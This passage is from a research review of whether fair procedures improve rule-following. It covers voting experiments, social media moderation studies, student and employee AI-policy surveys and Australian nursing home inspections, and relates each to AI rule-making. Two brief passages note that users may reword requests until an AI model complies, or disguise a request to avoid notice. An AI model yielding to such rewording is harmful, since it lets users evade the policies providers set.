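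Even a fair vote that is easy to hold includes only the people present at the time. In Langenbach and Tausch (2017), *Inherited Institutions*, 300 people in Bonn were split into two generations and played a single round of Tyran and Feld's game. Groups in the first generation either voted on the rule or had it decided by chance. Groups in the second generation inherited the result and learned how it was decided, but not how much their predecessors had contributed.

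The first generation contributed more under a rule it had voted for than under one imposed by chance. The second generation contributed about the same under an inherited rule whether its predecessors had voted for it or chance had imposed it. But when the first generation had voted the rule down, both generations contributed less than groups in which chance had left it out, and the reduction was similar in size for both.

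Langenbach and Tausch infer that a vote raises cooperation only among people who took part in it, and that rule-makers have to renew a law's legitimacy regularly. Many people affected by an AI rule will be in the position of the second generation. New engineers join labs after executives have signed a code, and new users accept policies that earlier users may have commented on. A failed vote on a safety rule could also leave matters worse than holding no vote.

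### A vote compared with a hearing

Players in these games had what Thibaut and Walker called decision control, or control over the outcome. Open drafting and public comment on AI rules let people give their views but not vote, unlike the ballots Facebook once held among its users. Evidence about voting may therefore apply only weakly to consultation.

*Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) tested both in a series of experiments in Sweden. In some of them, researchers gave school classes an average of about $290 to either donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a celebration. In one comparison, experts made the choice, and only some classes could discuss it first.

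Students who had been able to speak rated the process as fairer, but they were no more willing to accept the decision. The comparison involved only 118 students, so it could have missed a modest effect. In another comparison, students decided by direct vote, and adding a discussion did not make the process seem fairer. Perhaps people who already have a vote gain little from also having a hearing.

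A direct vote had more effect than a hearing, though not reliably. Esaiasson and colleagues made 15 comparisons between direct votes and decisions by experts or elected representatives, using the school classes and written scenarios about issues such as banning religious symbols in schools. In six of the 15, people were significantly more willing to accept the decision when it was made by direct vote.

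### Getting the preferred outcome

The same experiments recorded which outcome each person wanted. Across 27 of them, getting that outcome affected acceptance about twice as much as the decision procedure did. The researchers then asked a random sample of 1,001 Swedish adults to imagine that their municipality had decided whether to ban begging. They were much more willing to accept the decision if they agreed with it, but whether it came from a referendum or the local council made no detectable difference. *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* reports two survey experiments in which people likewise considered a decision much more acceptable when it went their way.

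In 25 of the 27 experiments, people also rated the process as fairer when they got what they wanted. This complicates the evidence for Tyler's theory. Perceived fairness was associated with acceptance in every experiment, as the theory predicts, but it partly reflected the result. When a lab praises how a regulator drafted a code, part of the reason may be relief at the code's contents.

Esaiasson and colleagues grant that people care about fair process, but argue that a government that already makes decisions in a reasonable way can gain little acceptance by improving its procedures further. A regulator might win over more labs by changing a testing rule than by adding another round of comments, but the labs might want a weaker rule.

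One of the two main replies to this argument is that the Swedish experiments asked people how willing they were to accept and comply with a decision, but did not observe whether anyone obeyed it. Dal Bó and colleagues did observe behaviour, and found that people who had all got the rule they wanted cooperated more when it had been chosen by vote. Their players also had a shared interest in cooperation, whereas people who disagree about a ban on begging want opposite things. A vote may do more to help people keep to a common goal than to help them accept a decision they opposed. Labs could be in either position, depending on whether they privately want a testing rule that also binds their rivals.

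The other reply, which Esaiasson and colleagues raise themselves, is that fair procedures may do little for any single decision but gradually build trust in the authority that makes the decisions. An experiment that ends within a school lesson cannot detect this.

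## Do social media users break fewer rules when moderation is fair and explained?

Social media companies, like AI providers, are private businesses that set rules for millions of people. They enforce those rules mostly by removing posts and suspending accounts. They also log the violations they detect, so researchers can track users' later violations without relying on self-reports. However, this research often needs a company's cooperation, and sometimes its funding.

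### Rule-breakers on Facebook, Twitter and Nextdoor

Tom Tyler has tested the theory on social media with Matt Katsaros, a former researcher at Facebook and Twitter, and others. In work published in 2021, they surveyed Facebook users who had recently had a post removed and matched their answers to the company's records. Users who thought the process had been fair were less likely to break the rules again, even after the researchers controlled for earlier violations. The pattern held for several kinds of violation, including nudity and harassment, according to *The Procedural Justice Framework for Tech Professionals*, a guide Katsaros co-wrote for the Social Media Governance Initiative at Yale Law School.

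The team also ran an experiment, which is stronger evidence. Some users, chosen at random, received an extra message in the week after the removal. They later posted fewer violations and submitted fewer appeals than users who got no message. SMGI calls the gain in rule-following "small but significant".

The reason the message worked is less clear. The team described it as a message about the fairness of Facebook's procedures in the original article, but as a lesson in Facebook's rules in the guide. If it was both, some users may have come to respect Facebook more, and others may just have learned what it bans. The drop in appeals is also ambiguous, because people stop appealing both when they accept a decision and when they think an appeal is pointless.

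*Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter* (Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed users who had broken a rule on abuse, hateful conduct or self-harm in the previous 30 days. Of the 186,405 users shown an invitation, 10,487 (5.6%) started the survey. Over the next 90 days, 22% of those people broke another rule. Users who had rated the process as fairer were less likely to do so (standardised beta = −0.05).

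A beta of −0.05 means that a one standard deviation increase in perceived fairness is associated with a 0.05 standard deviation decrease in reoffending. The standard deviation was about one point on a five-point scale for fairness ratings and 0.42 for reoffending, which was counted as 0 or 1. A user who rated the process one point fairer was therefore about two percentage points less likely to break a rule again (0.05 × 0.42 = 0.021). A diagram in the same article gives the beta as −0.07, which would make the difference about three points. Past violations predicted reoffending better, with a beta of 0.13, and the full model explained only 3% of the variation in reoffending.

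A two-point difference could still matter to a company that removes millions of posts, but only if fairness caused it. People who intend to keep insulting others may call the process unfair because of that intention. Users who cared more about free speech reoffended more, and those who cared more about safety reoffended less. The link with fairness remained after controlling for those two values, but other attitudes could explain it. The records also exclude violations that Twitter did not detect, and users who stopped tweeting could not reoffend. Twitter paid for much of the research, and two of its authors were part-time advisers to the company.

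Katsaros and colleagues also compared process with outcome. Twitter users' ratings of specific features of the process, such as respect and a chance to explain, were more closely linked to how fair they found it overall (0.52) than their agreement with the decision was (0.35). In the Swedish experiments, by contrast, the outcome mattered more than the procedure. The Twitter comparison is biased toward process because it relates opinions about the process to another opinion about the same process, whereas the Swedish researchers varied the procedure themselves.

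Katsaros, Nobo and Tyler reported a weaker result in 2025 from Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours who use their real names. They surveyed 1,004 users who had had content removed. According to the course notes *Psychology of Content Moderation*, perceived fairness had no significant relationship with later removals (beta = −0.032, p = 0.53). Those figures imply a margin of error of about 0.10 either way, so the true relationship could be zero or as strong as the one on Twitter. About a third of these users did not remember the removal. Volunteer neighbours also make many of Nextdoor's moderation decisions, so opinions of the company may matter less there. Users who thought moderation was fair visited the site slightly more often afterwards, but that doesn't show that they followed the rules more.

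### Explanations and visible rules

Other researchers have asked whether showing people the rules improves compliance. Much of this work was done on Reddit, where volunteer moderators set and enforce most of the rules in separate communities called subreddits.

In an experiment published in 2019, J. Nathan Matias randomly assigned 2,190 discussions in Reddit's science community to appear with or without a notice at the top stating the community's rules. First-time commenters were about 8 percentage points more likely to comply when the notice appeared. More newcomers also joined in, so the notice did not raise compliance by scaring people away.

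Kim, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *Promoting Online Civility Through Platform Architecture*, randomised whether people who joined newly formed discussion groups on Nextdoor saw community guidelines first. In groups that showed the guidelines, members reported fewer comments to moderators. Kim and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Twitter asked people who had written something offensive whether they wanted to reconsider, and 31% edited or deleted it.

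The evidence on explaining removals is weaker. Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who received an explanation had fewer posts removed later. They estimated that explaining every removal could make further removals 20% less likely. Explanations written as full comments seemed to work better than short labels. However, moderators chose which removals to explain. If they more often gave explanations to users who had made an honest mistake, those users might have improved without one.

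In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after each had a post removed. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate. Those who had read the community's rules beforehand were more likely to consider it fair. Users who thought the removal was fair were also more likely to say they would post again, which is a sign of goodwill but doesn't show that their next post would follow the rules.

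### Checking posts before people submit them

Reddit has also tried to prevent violations with a feature called Post Guidance. Moderators write automatic checks that run while a user is drafting a post. If the draft fails a check, the user sees a message, and moderators can set the check to block the post until the user fixes it. In a community for asking questions, for example, a check might reject any title that does not end in a question mark.

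*Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024) tested the feature on 97,616 people in 33 subreddits. Users were randomly assigned to have the feature or not, and the researchers followed each person for 28 days. Two of the four authors worked at Reddit.

| Outcome | Users without Post Guidance | Users with Post Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 48,793 | 48,823 |
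| Posts started | 85,421 | 80,593 |
| Posts submitted | 53,500 | 46,522 |
| Posts that stayed up | 23,268 | 24,527 |
| Share of submitted posts removed | 56.5% | 47.3% |

The number of removed posts, calculated as submissions minus posts that stayed up, was 27% lower with the feature (21,995) than without it (30,232). Most of the drop came from people submitting about 7,000 fewer posts, while only about 1,300 more posts stayed up. Some users evidently corrected their drafts, but more gave up or could not get past the check.

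The feature cut removals by Reddit's automatic filter by 35%, but it had no significant effect on removals by human moderators. Among people who submitted at least one post, human moderators removed 18% more posts from those who had the feature. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that some users changed a few words to get past the checks without fixing what was wrong with the post. The people who went on to post may also have differed from those who gave up, so the 18% figure is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

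An AI model that names the rule behind a refusal is similar to a platform that explains its moderation decisions. Users may drop the request, change it to follow the rule, or reword it until the model complies. A provider that counts only refusals could mistake users who got around the rule for users who learned it.

### Knowing the rule or respecting the rule-maker

Learning the rules could by itself explain most of these results. Of the Twitter users surveyed, 10% said that Twitter had no rules about behaviour and 16% were unsure, although Twitter had told all of them within the past month that they had broken one. A third said they had posted the rule-breaking tweet because they thought it was appropriate, and only 1.6% said they wanted to hurt someone. People who break a rule by mistake can follow it once they know it, even if they have no respect for the company. *Bystanders of Online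 Moderation* (2023) describes the benefits of removal explanations for users as educational, which fits this account.

A notice can also work as a threat, because a newcomer who sees the rules at the top of a discussion can infer that someone probably enforces them.

Fairness may reduce violations beyond the effect of information alone, but the evidence is weak. On Twitter, feeling respected correlated slightly more strongly with fewer later violations (−0.09) than understanding the reason for the removal did (−0.06), and neither correlation shows cause and effect. Information and fairness are also hard to separate, because people see a clear explanation as part of fair treatment. Jhaver's respondents who knew the rules were more likely to call a removal fair, so teaching people the rules might also make moderation seem more legitimate.

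The platform experiments above each compared people who received some message or check with people who received none. A cleaner test would give everyone the same information about a rule but vary how respectfully the company treated them. Wenzel came close to this with the Australian tax letters.

The distinction may not matter much to an AI provider when users break rules by mistake, because telling them the rule is easy and seems to help either way. It matters more when users understand a rule and dislike it. A student who wants an AI model to write a whole essay, or a customer who wants to use it for surveillance, may know that the policy forbids this. Stating the rule more clearly would do little to change their behavior, and the provider would have to rely on legitimacy, penalties or technical barriers.

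### Moderation by bots and by people

Tyler's theory gives a reason to prefer human moderators, who can listen to users and show them respect. SMGI reports that many users feel disrespected when they think only a computer has reviewed their case, and advises companies to say when a person was involved.

The largest study of Reddit moderation suggests the opposite. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) examined 11.8 million explained removals and similar moderation messages from January 2021 to December 2025, involving 9.3 million users. It compared messages from bots, from moderators' personal accounts and from accounts that a community's moderators share.

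Each user received two scores between 0 and 1. The self-censorship score was high if the person's posting fell unusually sharply afterwards. The resistance score was high if moderators went on to remove an unusually large share of the person's posts. Zhou and colleagues then defined

compliance = (1 − self-censorship) × (1 − resistance)

A user who scored 0.10 for self-censorship and 0.05 for resistance would have a compliance score of 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. Compliance here means staying active without many further violations, so someone who stops posting altogether scores badly despite breaking no rules.

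Compliance scores averaged 0.045 higher after a bot's message than after one from a personal account, and 0.078 higher than after one from a shared account. Much of this difference reflects people who kept posting. Differences in resistance were too small to mean much, since the typical user in all three groups scored close to zero. The results are therefore better evidence that bots help keep users than that they stop violations.

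Bots also deal with easier cases. They most often sent messages because a user's account had a problem, such as being too new or having too little karma, Reddit's measure of reputation. A user can fix that just by waiting.

| Reason for the message | Share of bots' messages | Share of personal accounts' messages | Share of shared accounts' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account problem | 55% | 15% | 18% |
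| Wrong format or structure | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| Harmful or illegal content | 0.5% | 4% | 7% |

The mix of cases can't be the whole explanation, because the bots' advantage held within each category and was larger for harmful content than for formatting mistakes. But cases also differ within a category, and moderators may leave the clear-cut ones to a bot and deal with stubborn users themselves. The researchers also identified bots by their usernames, which will have misclassified some accounts. The earlier analysis of 32 million posts found no difference in later removals between users who got their explanation from a bot and those who got it from a person.

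If bots really do as well as people, neutrality may be one reason. A bot applies the same test to everyone and has no personal grudge. Zhou and colleagues suggest that users find this less threatening than a rebuke from another person. They think shared accounts do worst because users can't tell whom they are dealing with and feel that an appeal is hopeless. Both ideas are guesses, since nobody asked the users what they thought. If neutrality is the reason, the theory still holds, but consistency matters more than the personal courtesy that police trials tried to improve. Alternatively, legitimacy may have little to do with it, and people may follow instructions because they are easy to follow.

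The wording of the messages offers some support for the second reading. Reasoned explanations were associated with less resistance when the problem was formatting, where the user could see exactly what to fix. For harmful content, longer messages were associated with more resistance, but moderators might write longer messages to their most difficult users, so the wording may not be the cause.

AI providers, which also use automated systems to enforce their policies, can't assume that a message from a human reviewer will produce better behaviour than an automatic one. But the Reddit bots mostly told people that their accounts were too new or their posts badly formatted. Closing the account of a business that depends on an AI model is much more serious, and the business's owner may care a good deal about reaching a person.

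### What people think of different moderators

Other studies measure only whether people see a moderation system as legitimate or fair. Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, asked a nationally representative sample of 3,000 Americans about imaginary panels that would decide whether online content was harmfully misleading. Respondents rated expert panels as more legitimate than panels of ordinary users or a computer algorithm.

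Ratings rose when a lay panel was larger, when it was politically balanced or represented the country, when its members had to know something about the subject, and when they could discuss the content. A lay panel with the best combination of these features was rated about as highly as the experts. Republicans trusted experts less than Democrats did, but still preferred them to a basic lay panel.

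In an earlier experiment, Facebook users judged individual decisions that the researchers attributed to paid contractors, algorithms, expert panels or juries of users. Users again rated expert panels well. But their view of a decision's legitimacy depended more on whether they agreed with it than on who had made it, much as in the Swedish experiments.

Giving people a sense of voice can be easy. Shim and Jhaver (2024), in *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, randomly assigned 2,936 Americans to one of 54 versions of a form for reporting a post. People felt they had more voice when the form included a comment box, and found the process more transparent when it displayed the community's guidelines. SMGI similarly argues that an appeal button alone lets users contest a decision but not tell their side of the story.

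None of these experiments recorded whether anyone followed a rule. Americans rated an algorithm as less legitimate than an expert panel, yet Reddit users were at least as compliant after hearing from a bot as after hearing from a person. These results don't directly contradict each other, because they concern different decisions and different people. Still, they make it risky to choose an enforcement system based on an opinion survey and expect compliance to follow.

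### Facebook's votes and the Oversight Board

The studies so far concern how companies apply their rules. Facebook once gave users a say in writing them. After an outcry over new terms of service in early 2009, it promised to put future changes to a vote if more than 7,000 people commented on them. The result would bind the company only if at least 30% of active users voted.

Turnout never came close.

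| Vote | Approximate number of voters | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 660,000 | About three-quarters backed the new terms | Adopted them |
| June 2012 | 340,000 | Nearly nine in ten opposed the changes | Adopted them anyway |
| December 2012 | 670,000 | Nearly nine in ten opposed changes that included an end to voting | Adopted them and abolished the votes |

Facebook had about a billion users by the last vote, so a binding result needed about 300 million votes. Fewer than one user in a thousand voted. Facebook argued that the system rewarded the number of comments over their quality. Critics could reply that few people will take the time to vote when the result almost certainly won't count.

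Nobody seems to have measured whether users followed the terms better after the 2009 vote, or worse after the company overrode them in 2012. The laboratory experiments on voting suggest that a large effect was unlikely, since almost no users voted and the company was free to ignore the result. An AI provider that let its users vote would face the same problem of scale, and a high turnout threshold would make most of its votes non-binding.

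Facebook later chose a small expert body instead. The Oversight Board, which began taking appeals in late 2020, reviews a selection of the company's decisions on individual posts. Its rulings on those posts are binding, but Facebook's parent company, Meta, can reject its advice on changing the rules. The board hears arguments and publishes its reasons, so users get some of the features Tyler associates with a fair procedure, but they do not get a vote.

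Surveys suggest that the public likes expert panels, but no published study appears to show that the board has changed how users behave. Such a change would be hard to detect. The board decides very few cases compared with the number of posts Meta removes, so most users never deal with it. Any broad effect would have to come from people knowing the board exists and trusting Meta more as a result. Meta has also kept changing its rules and filters since 2020, so a rise or fall in recorded violations could easily reflect those changes.

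## Do students and employees follow AI policies they consider fair?

Universities and employers also write rules for using AI, and they usually know the people their rules cover far better than a social media company knows its users. A university may require students to declare any help from AI, and a company may forbid staff to paste customer data into a public chatbot. Many students and employees admit to breaking such rules. Researchers have only begun to study whether people would break them less often if they thought the rules were fair.

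### How often people break AI policies

The largest survey of employees is the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), for which Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues questioned more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries. Almost half of those who used AI admitted they had "used AI in ways that contravene policies or guidelines" at work, and 48% had put company information, such as customer or sales data, into a public AI tool. The 48% includes 14% who said they did so only rarely.

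The answers were anonymous, but the researchers still suspect that people under-reported their breaches. Rates varied with the employer's policy:

| Employer's policy on generative AI, according to the employee | AI users who reported breaches of this kind |
|---|---|
| A ban | 67% |
| Guidance on use | 56% |
| No policy | 33% |
| Employee unsure | 38% |

The University of Melbourne and KPMG take this as a sign that bans may not work, but their survey can't show whether bans reduce AI use. It put the question only to people who use AI, so the figures mostly leave out employees who obeyed a ban by not using AI. A ban also makes ordinary use a breach, and some employers may have introduced one because staff were already misusing AI.

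The best-known figure for students comes from Chahna Gonsalves of King's College London. According to Kohli's *Disclosure or Disarray?*, Gonsalves found in 2024 that 74% of students who had used AI did not declare it, although a mandatory form asked them to. Kohli does not give the sample size or the wording of the question. The figure is probably self-reported too, since Gonsalves would have had to ask students about use they had not declared.

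Other surveys produce lower numbers because they ask about different behaviour. Times Higher Education's *Quarter of students 'believe AI-assisted work will go undetected'* (2025) reports a YouGov poll of 1,027 UK undergraduates in which one in seven admitted submitting assessed work that AI had partly or entirely produced, though some of their courses may have allowed this. Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026) reports that, in a survey of more than 6,000 UK students, 67% of AI users said they would not use it on an assessment if told not to. This figure measures stated intentions rather than past behaviour.

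Students may also hide breaches from researchers. In a 2023 study of nearly 1,400 undergraduates in Vietnam, Hung Manh Nguyen and Daisaku Goto estimated that cheating with AI was almost three times as common as students admitted, according to *Research*, an article in the newsletter The Cheat Sheet.

### Unknown and unclear rules

Many people do not know what the rules are. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) describes a software organisation where 41 of 65 staff were unaware of any AI policy and another 18 were unclear about its details. Only six said they knew the policy and followed it.

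Bischof, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the Rules Is Not Enough*, surveyed 151 students at a German university in late 2024, after their department had issued guidelines on AI. Only 26% said they knew the rules. The researchers then asked the 127 students who used AI whether their use complied:

| Does your use of AI follow the university's rules? | Share of AI users |
|---|---|
| Yes | 17% |
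| No | 6% |
| I do not know | 72% |
| No answer | 5% |

Many students who said they knew the rules were still uncertain. They may have known that guidelines existed but not whether they were allowed to, for example, ask a chatbot to correct their code.

Universities often spread their rules across several offices. Mehreen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Wording Matters*, collected 694 policy documents from 101 American universities and found a median of six per university. Every university had at least one document that left decisions to instructors, for example by telling students to check with them, so a student taking five courses could face five different rules. These students may break a rule without rejecting it, like the Twitter users who did not know that their posts were against the rules.

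### Detection, habit and convenience

Clear rules may have little effect if nobody enforces them. Theoharakis, Mylonopoulos and Papadopoulou (2025), in *AI's learning paradox*, surveyed 226 graduate business students in the UK about misconduct such as hiding AI use or disguising AI-written text. On a five-point scale, the students gave their university's policy an average rating of 4.1 for clarity but 2.9 for effective enforcement.

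The researchers estimated how strongly each factor predicted misconduct when the others stayed the same. Using AI out of habit was the strongest predictor (a standardised coefficient of 0.38). Effective enforcement weakly predicted less misconduct (−0.09), and the coefficient for clarity (−0.03) was too small to distinguish from zero. A further test suggested that clarity helped when students also thought the university enforced its policy, but Theoharakis and colleagues added that test after seeing their main results, so it needs repeating. The coefficient for habit may partly reflect opportunity, since people who use AI constantly have more chances to misuse it. The survey did not measure whether students thought the policy was fair.

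The 20 students Mehreen and colleagues interviewed gave similar reasons. One described a course that banned AI but seemed not to penalize students who used it. Another had seen classmates break a ban and get better grades. Several of the 20 teachers in the study did not trust software that claims to detect AI-written text, and one said their university discouraged its use.

Technical barriers can reduce breaches without changing anyone's opinion of the rule. In *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a study of critical infrastructure, participants from 27 organisations described staff use of AI tools their employer had not approved. Only one organisation reported no such use, which it credited to its early decision to block the tools, though staff there could still have used their own phones unnoticed.

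Convenience also matters. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 70% of employees who used AI for work used free public tools, while 42% used tools their employer provided. Better official tools may not be a simple remedy. In *Corporate AI Inadequacy and Employee Shadow Generative AI Usage*, a study of 340 employees, Liu, Shan and colleagues (2026) found that poor company tools frustrated people but also made them less afraid of falling behind in using AI. The two feelings related differently to whether employees turned to unapproved tools.

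Social approval is another influence. In *How to prompt ethical use?*, Tandoc, Seet and colleagues surveyed 540 students in Singapore about using ChatGPT for schoolwork. Students' intentions depended on whether they thought others would approve, how much control they felt they had, and what they expected to gain or lose. A student might therefore follow a rule because friends would disapprove of breaking it, regardless of whether the student thinks the university has the right to set it.

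The evidence considered here does not include the older research on workplace information-security rules, such as those on passwords and confidential files, although that research is a natural comparison.

### Perceived fairness and willingness to disclose

Du and He (2026), in *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of University Students' Willingness to Disclose AI Use*, come closest to testing the fairness explanation. They surveyed 546 students at several Chinese universities and estimated how students' perceptions of their university related to their feelings, and how those feelings related to their willingness to declare AI use.

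Students who thought their university's policies and assessment were fair felt more psychological safety, meaning that they could be open without fear of punishment or embarrassment (0.29). Those who felt safer were more willing to disclose (0.48). Multiplying the two coefficients gives the implied link between fairness and willingness:

0.29 × 0.48 ≈ 0.14

The same method gives implied links for the other perceptions. Stigma, for example, made students worry more about being judged. That worry reduced their willingness both directly and by making them feel less safe.

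| Student's perception | Implied link with willingness to disclose, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Teachers are supportive | +0.16 |
| Policies and assessment are fair | +0.14 |
| The university is supportive | +0.10 |
| Disclosure threatens privacy | −0.10 |
| The rules are uncertain | −0.12 |
| AI use carries a stigma | −0.18 |

Fairness mattered about as much as uncertainty and somewhat less than stigma. But all the answers came from a single survey, and students who liked their university may have rated everything about it favourably. Du and He also measured students' stated willingness rather than their behaviour. In the Gonsalves study, most AI users left a mandatory form unanswered or answered it untruthfully, so stated willingness may be a poor guide to behaviour.

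Even if fairness does increase disclosure, it may not do so through the sense of duty that Tyler's theory predicts. Psychological safety is closer to an expectation that being honest will not hurt the student, so students who feel safe may disclose simply because they see less risk in it. The measure of fairness covered assessment as well as policy, so it can't show whether students cared about how the university made its rules or only about how teachers would mark their work.

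*Examining EAP Students' AI Disclosure Intention* (Du and He, 2026), a separate survey of 324 students at one English-medium university in China, again found that students who felt safer were more inclined to disclose their AI use, while those who feared making a bad impression were less inclined. This survey too measured intentions.

### When honesty costs marks

Disclosure rules ask people to volunteer information that others may hold against them. A student could consider such a rule fair and still evade it, because declaring AI use may lead to a lower mark than hiding it.

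A small extension of Becker's model shows how this works. Suppose a student has already used AI. The student will disclose if

L < pF + D

where L is the number of marks the student expects to lose by disclosing, p the chance that staff will discover undisclosed use, F the penalty for hiding it, and D the weight of the student's sense of duty, also expressed in marks.

If a student expects to lose 6 marks by disclosing AI use and faces a 5% chance of a 40-mark penalty for hiding it, the expected penalty for hiding it is 2 marks. A sense of duty worth 3 marks brings the total incentive to disclose to 5 marks, which is less than the expected loss, so the student stays silent. Consulting students about the rule might raise their sense of duty to 5 marks, bringing the total to 7, and the student would then disclose. But a student who expected to lose 10 marks would still hide it. A credible promise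 not to mark down permitted use would solve the problem more directly, by bringing the expected loss from disclosing close to zero.

These numbers are invented, but the students Mehreen and colleagues interviewed described similar calculations. One expected instructors to see students who disclosed AI use as "lazy" and give them lower marks. Another decided not to ask whether AI was allowed, partly for fear of learning that it was forbidden while everyone else kept using it. Employees may reason the same way. *Hidden Generative AI Use in Consulting* argues that consultants may hide AI use because firms judge them on their analytical ability and originality, and they fear looking less capable.

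The evidence considered here covers the penalties people expect for disclosing AI use. It excludes experiments on whether teachers and managers actually penalise disclosure. Expecting a penalty can be enough to discourage honesty. Loughborough University notes in a blog post that declaration rules assume students believe an honest answer "will be interpreted fairly". It adds that students may also fail to declare AI use because they misunderstood or forgot the rule.

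Badly designed rules can place the heaviest burden on the people most willing to follow them. Jeannie Marie Paterson, a law professor at the University of Melbourne, told Kohli that disclosure should not be the sole basis for penalising students, because dishonest students would then do better than honest ones. Wonkhe's *Trained to stop learning* (2026), a report on UK students, likewise concludes that incoherent AI policies consistently punish the most conscientious. Students who see this may come to think the rule is unfair, so evasion could cause low legitimacy as well as result from it.

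Teachers may be able to make disclosing AI use feel less risky. One American student recalled an instructor who encouraged AI use and asked only for correct citations, which made disclosure feel routine. Mehreen and colleagues argue that telling students they are accountable for errors in AI output encourages openness, while warning them that passing off AI text as their own is dishonest encourages concealment. But instructors who choose the gentler wording may also be more relaxed about AI, and interviews can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the instructor's attitude. Randomly assigning the wording to different classes could separate them.

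Teachers would not necessarily learn much from more declarations of AI use. Several complained that students could describe very different uses in a single sentence that did not explain what the tool had contributed.

### Policies written with students

Some universities have invited students to help write the rules. In *Participatory, not Punitive* (2026), design students at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, produced ten policy recommendations over three workshops. One recommendation dealt with hypocrisy in how teachers use AI, and another called for everyone in a class to have the same AI tools for each assignment. Both are demands for consistent treatment, the criterion people ranked first in the studies Tyler reviewed.

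King's College London says an AI manifesto from its students' union is "directly influencing" its policies on AI in education. If King's repeated the Gonsalves study, it could see whether more students now declare their AI use. But a change would be hard to attribute to the manifesto, because students' habits and the university's guidance will also have changed.

A better test would give some classes a policy written with their students and give other classes the same policy without consulting them, then compare what the students did. We know of no such test of an AI policy. The voting experiments in Bonn suggest that researchers should also follow the next year's students, who would inherit a policy they had no part in writing.

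### AI providers' own usage policies

The studies of students and employees concern rules set by a university or an employer. The evidence considered here does not cover how AI providers announce their usage policies, whether users can comment on them or appeal an account ban, or whether any provider publishes figures on repeat violations. It therefore does not show whether fairer procedures make users follow providers' policies.

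The disclosure problem could also arise there. A security researcher who openly asks an AI model to analyse malicious software might fear losing their account, while someone who disguises the same request might go unnoticed. An appeal could correct a mistaken ban, but the researcher would appeal only if they believed a truthful explanation would help.

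## Do companies comply more when regulators consult them and treat them fairly?

A company has no feelings, so a regulator's fairness can change its behaviour only through the people who make its decisions. In a company, the sense of duty that Tyler describes has to survive several stages:

- Managers meet the regulator and set the budget for compliance. Those who feel respected may argue for more safety testing.
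- Staff do the work, and may never have met anyone from the regulator.
- Owners may want a quick return on their money, however well the regulator treated the managers.
- Competitors affect the price of complying. A delay for testing costs a lab more if its rivals release their models on time.

Companies that resent a fine can also recover the money at other people's expense. *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1996) quotes the head of an American nursing home association as saying that an owner who thinks a fine is unfair will recover the money by spending less on residents' food. A lab's managers could likewise pay a fine they resent by cutting the safety team's budget.

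Fair treatment may affect company conduct through employees. In surveys published in 2005, Tyler and Steven Blader applied the theory to workplaces, where it predicts that fair management makes staff more willing to follow company rules. Employees who saw their company's rules as legitimate and in line with their own values reported following them more, and these views mattered more than the rewards and punishments they expected.

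This suggests that lab staff who think management is fair may carry out the lab's testing policy more carefully. But the surveys relied on employees' own accounts and covered company rules rather than the law. If managers tell staff to cut corners on a legal requirement, loyalty to the company could make a breach more likely.

### Inspections of Australian nursing homes

Makkai and Braithwaite provide the best evidence on companies' actual conduct. They describe their study as the first quantitative test of whether procedural justice affects corporate rather than individual compliance.

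In 1987 the Australian government took over nursing home inspections from the states and introduced 31 standards on health care, privacy, safety and other matters. At least two inspectors, one of them a nurse, spent an average of six and a half hours in each home and decided whether it met each standard. They then discussed their ratings with the staff, sometimes returning to gather more information, and agreed on a plan to fix any problems.

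Inspectors visited 410 homes and returned to 341 of them, mostly 18 to 20 months later. Each home's score, from 0 to 31, was the number of standards it met. The researchers tested whether homes improved more between visits if their chief executives, known as directors of nursing, thought the inspectors were fair. The main analysis covers 192 homes because 103 had changed director between visits and some directors did not reply.

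| Director's view of the inspections | Correlation with the director's satisfaction with the system | Did it predict improvement? |
|---|---|---|
| Control: inspectors listened, and the director influenced the ratings | 0.44 | Yes |
| Inspectors respected the director's rights | 0.46 | No |
| Mistakes and unfair treatment could be put right | 0.44 | No |
| Inspectors were consistent | 0.38 | No |
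| Inspectors were impartial | 0.27 | No |
| The ratings were accurate | 0.08 | No |
| Overall fairness (the first five combined) | 0.54 | No |

Directors who thought the inspectors were fair were much more satisfied with the system, but their homes did not improve significantly more than others. A regulator that surveyed only the directors' opinions would have greatly overestimated the effect of fairness on compliance.

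Nursing homes improved more when their directors felt they had control, meaning that they had been heard and had influenced the ratings. This was the only measure of fair treatment with a positive result. Makkai and Braithwaite had expected it to matter most, partly because they had watched 58 inspections, so they did not simply pick it out afterwards.

There are two other possible explanations for the result. Assertive directors may have talked inspectors into giving better ratings without improving care. Makkai and Braithwaite think this unlikely, because when independent inspectors rated the same 50 homes, their scores agreed very closely (correlations of 0.93 to 0.96). Cause and effect could also run the other way. Directors answered the questions about control after the second inspection, so those whose homes had just done well may have been more willing to say that inspectors listened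 to them. Makkai and Braithwaite acknowledge that only better designs, ideally experiments, could settle the direction.

The measure of control also combined having a chance to speak with having influence on the ratings, which Thibaut and Walker distinguished as process control and decision control. The study therefore can't show whether a chance to speak would have been enough without influence.

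Praise from inspectors also predicted improvement. The researchers asked inspectors how often they used eight kinds of encouragement, such as giving credit for improvements. Each extra point on this scale was associated with 0.62 more standards met at the second visit, after adjusting for the first score. The scale had a standard deviation of 2.43, so homes whose inspection team gave praise one standard deviation more than average met about 1.5 more standards (0.62 × 2.43). Inspectors reported their own habits, so this finding doesn't depend on directors' memories.

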